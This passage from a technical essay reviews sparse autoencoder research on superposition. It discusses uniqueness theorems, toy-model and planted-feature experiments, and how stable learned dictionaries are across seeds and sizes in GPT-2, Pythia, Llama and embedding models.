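where $p$ stands for the parent and $c$ for the child. The right-hand side keeps the parent's direction but raises its strength on jazz texts, and subtracts some of the parent from the child's direction. Both latents are active on exactly the same texts as before, and the number of active latents is unchanged.

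Suppose that a text has music at strength 1 and jazz at 0.5, and the two directions are perpendicular. With $\mu = 0.4$, the rival dictionary gives music a strength of 1.2, and its new jazz direction has an overlap of −0.37 with music. Deleting the jazz part of the state leaves 1 unit of music under the original dictionary and 1.2 under the rival. The two dictionaries therefore have the same number of latents, each active in the same cases, but differ in how separate the latents are and what removing one would do. What the experimenter removes depends on the decomposition, which is a problem for discrete tokening.

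Theorem 3 extends the recovery principle to families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. The requirement is the same, except that $p_i$ is now the frequency of the parent and the tail counts families beyond the first $m/3$. Because of the identity above, the theorem guarantees that the dictionary has latents with nearly the right patterns of activity, but guarantees nothing about their directions.

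Even the patterns depend on the strengths varying. If music and jazz always had equal strength on jazz texts, a single latent for the sum of the two directions could describe those texts, and the music latent would be inactive on them. That dictionary would be sparser and still have no error. Theorem 3 excludes such cases because its definition of a regular distribution requires the strengths of parent and child to vary over a full range of combinations.

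### What real activations may violate

The assumption that is hardest to defend is that true features exist at all. *From superposition to sparse codes* argues that classifiers learn the hidden variables behind their data up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding can then recover the variables themselves. The first step assumes that such variables generated the data, which the paper concedes is somewhat controversial. Shi and colleagues add that a linear theorem of this type, discussed in one of the works they review, assumes as many hidden variables as dimensions, which excludes superposition.

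Activations may also not be exact sparse sums. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to a third of the variance unexplained, and curved features such as release dates may not be sums of a few fixed directions. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE returns a reconstruction whether or not the assumptions hold, so a good reconstruction isn't evidence that they do.

Nobody knows $K$, and it probably varies between inputs, since a long legal argument presumably involves more features than a greeting. In Theorem 1, $K$ is the lowest description length at which an exact dictionary exists, so it could be determined from exact data. With approximate data, the analyst always has to choose a trade-off between error and sparsity.

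Strictly speaking, no language model with a maximum input length has rich inputs. It accepts a finite number of texts, so it has a finite number of activation vectors, and a finite number of lines through the origin contains them all. The condition idealizes a large and varied set of inputs, for which the finite results of Hillar, Sommer and Garfinkle are a better guide. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a different idealization, assuming that all features are active independently and equally often, which is plainly false of "music" and "jazz". Even when an experimenter builds the features and knows that the conditions roughly hold, an SAE may fail to find them, because training may not reach the best answer even when it is unique.

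The requirement that features vary in strength seems the most serious problem for beliefs. Whether a text is in French is close to a yes-or-no matter, and many of the theorems on how much a layer can hold treat features as on or off. If the network's features are on or off, they resemble the colours and shapes with fixed strengths, and the uniqueness theorems don't rule out a decomposition that merges them into combinations.

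### What uniqueness would show about vehicles

If the atomic theory is true of a network, the network has canonical units, at least among features that don't always occur with another feature. Two SAEs could still learn different features because one is too small, is too sparse, or was trained on too little of some kind of text.

That conclusion assumes that the sparsest description identifies the network's representational vehicles, and it is fair to ask why it should. The best reply is that features can be read reliably from a layer in superposition only if few are active at once, so a network that works must have sparse features of some kind. But this doesn't show that the network uses the fewest active features possible.

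The six-feature network represents coloured shapes differently from the one Olah described, which has a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. With fixed strengths, though, the sparsest description of both networks has nine entries with one active, and it is unique among descriptions with one active entry. In the six-feature network, going from a blue circle to a blue square changes the vector in exactly the same way as going from a red circle to a red square. In Olah's network, the two changes involve different neurons. A method that looked for such regularities would distinguish the networks, but one that looked only for sparsity would not.

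Uniqueness also doesn't show that later layers use the entries on the list. Hänni and colleagues' random layer makes every pair of its inputs readable without using any pair, and a theorem about one layer's activation vectors doesn't cover what later layers do with them. Uniqueness doesn't determine content either, because the theorems use no information about the inputs except which vectors they produce. A latent that the data identify uniquely could still have any of several contents.

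## Experiments on networks whose features are known in advance

Even when only one list of features fits the data, a training run may not find it. We can't check this with a language model because nobody has the true list. Researchers therefore build small test cases in which they choose a set of features, generate activation vectors from it or train a tiny network on it, and compare the features they recover with the ones they chose.

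### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022 this design supplied the first clear demonstration that a trained network will put features in superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used a network that takes a list of feature values $x$, compresses it into fewer numbers and tries to reproduce the list:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, $Wx$ is the activation vector, and $W^\top$ is used to recover the features from it. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

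When five features are always present, a network with two dimensions stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stores all five, as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31 and the others −0.81, so when a single feature is active, the ReLU and a small negative bias can filter out all the interference. The same network without the ReLU never represents more features than it has dimensions.

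A network with one dimension and two equally important features shows why sparsity matters. Suppose that each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. The network can keep one feature and always guess the average value of the other, which gives an average squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it can point the two in opposite directions, so that errors occur only when both are active, which gives an average squared error of $p^2/3$. If both features are always active, the error is 0.083 for dropping one and 0.333 for opposite directions. If each is active a tenth of the time, the errors are 0.031 and 0.003. They are equal at $p = 4/7$, where the better weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1) as $p$ falls. Elhage and colleagues found such abrupt changes in both their calculations and trained networks, and called them phase changes.

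The five vehicles here are easy to count from $W$, because a feature's direction has a length close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't.

Elhage and colleagues also showed, in limited cases, that a network can compute in superposition. Computing the absolute value of a number normally takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, and a trained network can put several of these small circuits in superposition. They warned that it was very unclear how much of their findings would generalize to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to their set-up.

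### Features that occur together

The features in most of these experiments occurred independently, unlike the topics of ordinary text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used the same kind of network with co-occurrences from real text. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding words like "the". Each input records which of those words appear in one passage, so the true features are known and correlated as words are.

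Interference can help when features tend to occur together. In an extreme case, two features are always on or off together and the layer has one dimension. If both features have a direction of 0.707, the readout for the first is half its own value plus half the value of the second. This is exactly right because the two values are equal, and half of it comes from interference. In the trained network, "December" contributes to the readout for "Christmas" in this way. If a passage mentions every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" cancel out.

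This arrangement also needs smaller weights. A network that filters out interference with a ReLU needs directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths total about 10,000 for 10,000 words. A network that relies entirely on correlations in a layer of 1,000 dimensions needs a total of only 1,000. Penalizing large weights, as is common when training language models, therefore favours overlapping directions for related words. Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words when they compressed the 10,000 words into 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added a penalty on large weights.

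In a smaller test with 12 features whose correlations run in a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six or more it switched to opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. The months in the Wikipedia experiment also form a circle, even in the raw word data before any network processes it.

This matters for the weekday circles in language models, which could be one vehicle or seven. In this network, the circle is made of twelve features by construction, since there is a separate output for each month. So finding a circle doesn't show that there is only one vehicle. But the twelve features may not be separable in the way discrete tokening requires. In the extreme case above, deleting the second feature halves the readout for the first. A network may perform better because its vehicles for related contents aren't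 separate.

### Recovering a planted dictionary

An SAE can fail to recover features even when they are not in superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, all at right angles to one another, with 11 active on average. They trained three SAEs on 15 million vectors each, setting a different average number of active latents for each. The SAE with 11 active latents learned the 50 features exactly. With 18, many latents matched single features but others were mixtures of features, and with 5, every latent was a mixture.

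The SAE with 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. Because SAE training minimizes this error, it favors the SAE's dictionary over the true one.

A small example adapted from their proof shows how this happens. Feature 1 occurs alone in 40 percent of inputs and together with feature 2 in another 40 percent, always at strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. The true dictionary misses feature 2 whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. A dictionary with one latent for feature 1 and another for the combination has no error. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the true dictionary and allowed it an average of 1.8 active latents on data with an average of 2 active features, training moved it away from that dictionary. Each latent gained a positive component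 of any feature that tended to occur with its own, or a negative component of any that tended not to. On this account, a latent for French poetry may include a small negative component for Harry Potter, because the two topics rarely occur together.

Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by their error at a given level of sparsity. If that level allows too few active latents, an SAE with the correct features would have higher error than one with incorrect features. The best level also depends on the size of the dictionary. For an SAE with only 25 latents, it was about 7.6 active latents instead of 11, and the latents were still somewhat mixed. The best number of active latents can therefore differ from the number of planted features active in the data.

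In the other recovery experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) planted features that break the uniqueness conditions. They used 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions spread over the whole space, and the other twenty lay in a single plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent. Each activation vector was the sum of eight features at strength 1. They trained SAEs from several random seeds and counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had a latent within about 46 degrees of it.

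Latents for the eighty features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the planted directions. Latents for the other twenty reappeared about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs recovered the subspace shared by the twenty features but not the individual directions in it. They infer that the SAEs recovered the subspace because the latents for these features spanned fewer effective dimensions than the other latents, and the regions they spanned were more alike across seeds than chance would predict.

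That is weaker than finding the plane. If an SAE had placed just five latents in the plane at random angles, any other latent in the plane would have a match about three times in four. A rate of one in four suggests that most of these latents pointed partly out of the plane, or that very few were in it.

The twenty directions were present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues took the inputs on which only one unstable latent was active, subtracted the part that the stable latents explained, and sorted the remainders into twenty clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the planted directions than the SAE's own latents were. The procedure requires knowing that there are twenty directions, which nobody would know about a real model. Still, it shows that separate directions can exist even when an SAE fails to find them. Putting the improved directions back into the SAE did not improve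 its reconstructions, so the training objective did not favour them.

Planted features also allow a test of whether two networks represent the same things. In Liu, Issa and colleagues' *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), two networks have identical features but compress them with different random matrices. Standard similarity measures applied to the activations depend on how each network compresses the features. For 1,000 uncorrelated features in 100 dimensions, the calculated similarity is about 0.09, where identical representations score 1. A pair of networks that shares only some features can score higher than a pair that shares all of them, if the second pair is more compressed. After recovering the features with an SAE trained on the true values, Liu and colleagues could predict one network's activations from the other's features almost perfectly,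 as long as the layer was large enough for the features to be recoverable.

This answers the claim in the 1990 argument that networks storing the same fact need not have anything in common that a connectionist could describe. Liu and colleagues' networks look just as unrelated, yet they share every feature. But discovering this required a method that could separate the features and an experimenter who already knew them.

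### Counting every explanation of a small network

Another approach chooses the task in advance instead of the features, and uses a network small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which take zeros and ones and return zero or one. Their main example is XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

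They searched in two ways. One was to find circuits, subsets of the network's neurons and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then try to label each neuron in the circuit with a logic gate. The other was to start from an algorithm for XOR and look for groups of neurons that match its intermediate steps. A group qualified only if changing its neurons' state changed the network's output in the same way that changing the matching step changed the algorithm's output.

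The first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Together they had 45,543 consistent labellings, an average of about 536 per circuit. The second search tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

Some of this variety comes from the labels. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when either is on alone, and 2 when both are on. An analyst who sets the threshold between 0 and 1 will say the neuron computes OR, and one who sets it between 1 and 2 will say it computes AND. If the later neurons fit either reading, both labellings pass, although they assign different contents to the same vehicle.

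As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match in the second search. The counts are too low, since the researchers left out the largest circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which must compute many things with its neurons, allows fewer explanations. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

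The total from the first search overstates the disagreement. Many of the circuits presumably differ only by a neuron or connection that has little effect, and a subset that can compute XOR on its own may not be what the whole network uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest, as one way forward, a stricter criterion that requires a causal reason for leaving out each part. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test and support two different algorithms.

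### From planted features to language models

The failures in these experiments carry over to language models better than the successes do. If an SAE with too few active latents goes wrong on orthogonal features and unlimited clean data, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a real layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of the same problem in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. When they lowered the number of active latents below about 200, the latents began to overlap much more, as they did with planted features. The SAEs also did best at about 200 on tests of whether a few latents can identify a known property of the text. Many publicly available SAEs use fewer than 100, so many published latents may be mixtures of features. But 200 isn't the correct count of active features. With 750 active latents, some seemed cleaner and others worse, and there may be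 no single setting that suits them all.

The successes depend on someone having decided what the features are. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues and of Prieto and colleagues, the loss function has one term and the network one output for each feature. The two SAE recovery experiments have no underlying network, only vectors that a program made by adding up directions. A language model, by contrast, is trained only to predict the next token, and nothing in that training specifies "Golden Gate Bridge" as a feature the network must track.

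Elhage and colleagues wanted a definition of "feature" that would count "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture. Their working definition was that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, which they admitted is slightly circular. In a toy model the experimenter stipulates which properties are features, but for a real network that is the question to be answered.

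All of the recovery experiments also plant discrete directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they studied no other kind of feature. The dispute over release dates and days of the week is about whether the features of language models are discrete directions. Recovering planted directions shows only that an SAE can find such directions where they exist.

Experiments of this kind would help more if they planted different structures and looked for differences that an analyst could detect without knowing what was planted. Gerasimov and colleagues' plane of twenty features is a start. The latents for that plane changed from one seed to the next while the others stayed the same, and researchers can check for this in a real model by training the same SAE with two different seeds.

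## Comparing dictionaries trained on the same model

Researchers can train several SAEs on the same model, varying only the random seed, the dictionary size or the training texts, and check which latents recur. They can do this without knowing the network's true features, but they need a rule for deciding when latents in two dictionaries are the same.

### When are two latents the same?

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the 500th latent in one has no connection to the 500th in another. Researchers usually match latents by direction instead. They count two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions (the dot product, for directions of length 1) is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

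Random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so unrelated latents almost never pass this test. A match means that both dictionaries have learned something in common.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard for treating two latents as the same. If latents A and C each have a similarity of 0.7 with B, A and C can be perpendicular to each other. A then matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. Sameness should be transitive, and this kind of matching isn't, so the number of distinct latents can depend on how they are counted. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs and removed duplicates by going through them in a fixed order, keeping each one whose similarity to every latent already kept was below 0.7. A different order could leave a different number.

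The coloured shapes from Leask and colleagues show a worse problem. Suppose a small dictionary has perpendicular directions for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one has only the nine combinations. The direction for "blue square" lies halfway between "blue" and "square", so its cosine similarity with each is 0.707, just enough for a match. Requiring one-to-one pairs doesn't help, because red can pair with red circle, green with green square, blue with blue triangle, circle with green circle, square with blue square, and triangle with red triangle. All six latents of the small dictionary then have a match in the large one, which contains none of them. Raising the threshold to 0.71 would leave all six unmatched.

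One can also compare latents by correlating their activations over many texts. If the nine coloured shapes are equally common, the "blue" and "blue square" latents have a correlation of 0.5, so they don't match at a threshold of 0.7.

The threshold can change the result a lot. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 131,072 latents from two different models in this way and found about 11,000 matches at a correlation of 0.7 and 27,000 at 0.5. Leask and colleagues used a cosine threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Google's Gemma 2 2B, after exploring the data. Whether latents are paired one-to-one or each is matched to its nearest neighbour seems to matter much less. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical sets of matches.

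### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and only the starting weights differed.

Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the decoder directions, which make up the dictionary, and once using the encoder directions, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. Most of the rest were far from their partners, so the result doesn't seem to come from many pairs falling just below the threshold.

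They then trained seven more SAEs. About 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents, trained from different seeds on Llama 3 8B, the largest model studied, shared only 30 percent of their latents. In experiments on Pythia, the overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training.

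Agreement across seeds also depended on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero. L1 SAEs, which use the penalty on total strength described earlier, agreed more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. This difference partly explains why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used L1 training and smaller dictionaries, reported that seeds share more than 90 percent of their latents.

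An unmatched latent can still make sense to a person. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it predicted well which texts would activate it. Its closest available partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

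Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, comparing only decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs. About 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

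To compare how much stable and unstable latents contribute, they deleted some stable latents from the SAE's reconstructions and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents are active on about 0.44 percent of tokens and unstable ones on about 0.18 percent, so the second deletion removed roughly 1.6 times as many activations. Even so, it barely affected reconstruction accuracy and did little harm to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Deleting the stable latents did far more damage, probably in part because they reach higher activations.

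Stable and unstable latents respond to different things. When a language model wrote descriptions of the latents, the word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of those for unstable latents, such as one for words starting with "Tro", and in 11 percent of those for stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 32 percent of descriptions of stable latents, such as one for "no longer" and similar expressions, and in 4 percent of those of unstable latents.

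Unstable latents are not random directions, though. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents effectively occupied about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable latents. They also found that the main dimensions of the unstable region in one SAE described the unstable latents of other SAEs well. They infer that SAEs often find the same region and divide it up differently each time, as happened with the plane of twenty planted features.

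This is a reasonable explanation of some of the disagreement, but it doesn't help much with counting vehicles, because one could choose an enormous number of different lists of directions in a region with 450 dimensions.

Stability depends on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds. Automatically written descriptions of the latents still scored well, so those scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

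### Same data, different size

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues cite the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

Splitting of this kind is compatible with canonical units. If larger dictionaries only divided broad latents into narrower ones, the network could have a finest level of division that a large enough dictionary would reach. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries do anything else. They used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and a method called stitching, in which they inserted a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error.

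If inserting a latent lowers the error, the smaller SAE lacked some of the information it carries, and Leask and colleagues call the latent novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now represents it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent and swap it for the similar latents in the smaller SAE instead of adding it. Because testing every combination would take too long, they sorted the latents by cosine similarity to those in the smaller SAE and counted any below a threshold as novel.

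Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had similarities to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smaller SAE's errors came partly from latents missing from its dictionary.

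Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one. Splitting can't explain these, since a latent that split from a broader one should resemble only that one. They look more like a "blue square" latent, which lets the SAE represent a combination of features with one active latent instead of two.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. This meta-SAE rewrites each latent's direction as a sum of a few directions from a shorter list. They applied one with a list of 2,304 directions to a dictionary of 49,152 latents, using about four directions per latent. The latent for Albert Einstein was a mixture of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby included directions for sports, Ireland and words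 starting with R.

Leask and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's components and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size, and replacing them with those latents made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. The researchers conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic.

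That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the latents' supposed parts leave out nearly half of what distinguishes them. Directions can also share components without being compounds. In Prieto and colleagues' word network, for example, related words have overlapping directions although each word is a separate feature. A meta-SAE trained on those directions could easily describe "December" partly by a component it shares with "Christmas". The geometry of the dictionary doesn't show whether the Einstein latent is a compound of "scientist" and "German" or a single feature whose direction overlaps with theirs.

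### Latents that persist

The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues predicts more agreement than this, since larger dictionaries should keep the common atoms that smaller ones find. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on embeddings of about 90 million texts. They count a latent as persistent if its direction has a match of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary.

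The table gives the results for three of the sizes. The seed column compares two Gemini dictionaries of the same size.

| Latents in dictionary | Matched with another seed (Gemini) | Persist in all larger dictionaries (Gemini) | Persist in all larger dictionaries (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) |
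| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) |

The figure of about 70 percent that Peng and colleagues emphasize is for dictionaries with 4,096 latents, the size with the highest persistence of these three. At 32,768 latents, fewer than half persist, although they have to persist through only two larger dictionaries instead of five.

In the smallest dictionary, 92 percent of latents matched across two seeds, but 41 percent of those latents did not persist in larger dictionaries. A latent can therefore be highly reproducible at one size without being a basic unit, presumably because every run produces the same mixture.

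Matching a latent to a compound that contains it, such as "blue" to "blue square", could inflate these numbers. But when Peng and colleagues compared the latents' activity instead of their directions, 59.7 percent of the 4,096 Gemini latents and 66.4 percent of the Nemotron latents persisted. "Blue" and "blue square" would fail that test, so such false matches can't account for most of the result.

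Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different collections of text. Between 26 and 59 percent of directions matched across pairs of collections, or 25 to 57 percent when neither latent in a pair was allowed any other possible partner. For comparison, they computed principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most. At most 15 percent of these matched across collections, and the median was 1 percent.

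Most of these collections overlap, however. One contains all the texts, and only two of the ten pairs share no source dataset. The lower end of the range is probably the better estimate for SAEs trained on really different text, though it is still far above what principal components achieve.

The most surprising prediction is that broad latents lost through splitting should return in larger dictionaries. In the 512-latent Gemini dictionary, the best latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96 percent of the words beginning with "ab". In the 2,048-latent dictionary it was active on only 24 percent of them, because a separate latent now represented "ab". This is close to what researchers call feature absorption. In the largest dictionary, the best "a" latent was active on 95 percent of the "ab" words, even though "ab" still had its own latent.

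Peng and colleagues explain splitting by the number of latents a dictionary has available for a family of features. Suppose a network has separate features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent for the family, an SAE learns a mixture that is mostly "pet". With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent is active for all pets. With three, it can learn the original features. On this account, splitting occurs at intermediate dictionary sizes and can disappear when the dictionary is large enough.

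Peng and colleagues also allowed more active latents in the larger dictionaries, raising the limit from 32 to 128. When they used a limit of 128 for the smaller dictionaries too, the drop and recovery disappeared. They acknowledge that splitting may mainly come from allowing too few active latents. If so, the broad latents return because of the looser limit, and dictionary size matters less than it first appears.

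### Why the results differ

The results of Paulo and Belrose and of Peng and colleagues are closer than their headline figures of "only 30 percent" and "about 70 percent". Much of the difference between those figures comes from comparing a large dictionary with a small one. At 32,768 latents, Peng and colleagues found that 54.5 percent matched across seeds, and Paulo and Belrose found 42 percent. Peng and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match with the same partner.

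Sparsity explains part of the disagreement about compounds. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues used, the average number of active latents stayed at 42 to 44 while the dictionary grew from 3,072 latents to 98,304. Peng and colleagues would expect compounds in large dictionaries with so few active latents. They report a sign that the compounds disappear when the dictionary is larger and more latents can be active. Among 22 latents chosen for words with particular beginnings, the median similarity between directions fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents, with 64 active, to 0.008 at 131,072, with 128 active. Running a meta-SAE on these larger, less sparse dictionaries would be a stronger test.

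Allowing more latents to be active makes seeds agree less. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, the unstable share rose from 5 to 12 percent. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents, raising the limit from 32 to 128 reduced persistence from 72.6 to 58.7 percent. A researcher who chooses the sparsity that gives the best agreement may therefore choose one that merges features, since every seed could settle on the same mixture. Such merging happened with planted features when too few latents could be active.

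The type of model may matter too. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, mainly for search, whereas the SAEs on GPT-2, Pythia and Llama were trained on a vector for every token. Many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 respond to fragments of words, and a vector that summarizes a text probably carries less information about those. Peng and colleagues say testing text-generating models is a natural next step. Until someone does, their results are weak evidence about the layers of a chatbot.

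The share of unstable latents also varies among text-generating models. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.5 percent of 16,384 latents were unstable. In a middle layer of Pythia 160M, the share rose from 6 percent at 16,384 latents to 47 percent at 65,536, but in an early layer of GPT-2 it fell from 22 to 9 percent over the same range. The tendency Paulo and Belrose reported, for larger dictionaries to agree less, is therefore not universal.

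### What the numbers count

Thirty percent of a 131,072-feature dictionary is about 39,000 features, and 72.6 percent of a 4,096-feature dictionary is about 2,970. People cite the 30 percent result as evidence of instability, but its count is about thirteen times larger.

The 39,000 latents are those in one Llama dictionary that have a close counterpart in one other dictionary of the same size. The 2,970 directions are those in a small dictionary for Gemini's text vectors that have a counterpart in each of five larger dictionaries. Neither number is an estimate of how many features a model has. The number of Gemini directions that persist was 303 for a dictionary of 512 latents, 2,974 for 4,096 and 15,881 for 32,768, and it shows no sign of levelling off as the dictionary grows.

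If the atomic theory is true, these numbers are incomplete counts that larger dictionaries will improve on. But an analyst can also count the latents that appear in only one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, each with 32,768 latents, and about 11,500 latents in each have no counterpart in the others. Across all nine, that makes more than 100,000 latents that occur only once. The total number of distinct latents grows with every new seed, while the number shared by all runs is a minimum that depends on dictionary size.

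None of these numbers is a count of beliefs, even if each belief has its own vehicle. Paulo and Belrose's shared latents include one for percent signs and one for adverbs such as "often", and the Gemini dictionaries have latents for food, potatoes and hash browns. These latents stand for things and properties, not propositions. A dictionary of activations also leaves out standing beliefs.

### Making dictionaries agree

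SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different dictionaries, so researchers have tried to design SAEs that learn more similar ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and about 60 active at a time.

| SAE type | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
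| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work under several limits on the number of active latents. In this comparison, the SAE types with more stable latents explain less of the variance. Weighting the loss toward directions in which activations vary little also reduced instability, but it made reconstruction substantially worse.

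Archetypal SAEs tie each latent to typical examples from the training data. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, this reduced instability in vision models, for which the method was designed, but they couldn't get competitive reconstructions with it on text. Another approach orders the latents and requires progressively longer initial portions of the list to reconstruct the activations on their own. Matryoshka SAEs also build a hierarchy into the dictionary. Peng and colleagues think that large ordinary SAEs with suitable sparsity may make a built-in hierarchy less necessary, because they recover broad and narrow features together.

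Agreement of this kind is not, by itself, evidence about the network, because it is easy to produce. An analyst who always used GPT-2's 768 neurons as the dictionary would get the same list every time. Principal components are also the same each time for a given dataset, since the method has no random seed, but they mostly change when the data change. A shared seed can also be an unnoticed source of agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma.

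A constraint is better evidence about a network's structure if it barely worsens reconstruction. If the network really had the structure that the constraint imposes, an SAE that obeys it should reconstruct the activations about as well as one that doesn't. The L1 penalty does poorly on this test, since it makes dictionaries more stable but lowers explained variance by about six points. Part of that loss may occur because L1 training is known to shrink the strengths of active latents, though. The random-weight control could serve as a second check. If a method produces just as much agreement on an untrained network, the agreement comes from the method and not from anything the network learned.

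In their best attempt, Gerasimov and colleagues imposed no structure. They trained many ordinary TopK SAEs, pooled their latents, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard benchmarks. The separate runs found these latents without any pressure to agree, so their agreement is the most informative kind so far.

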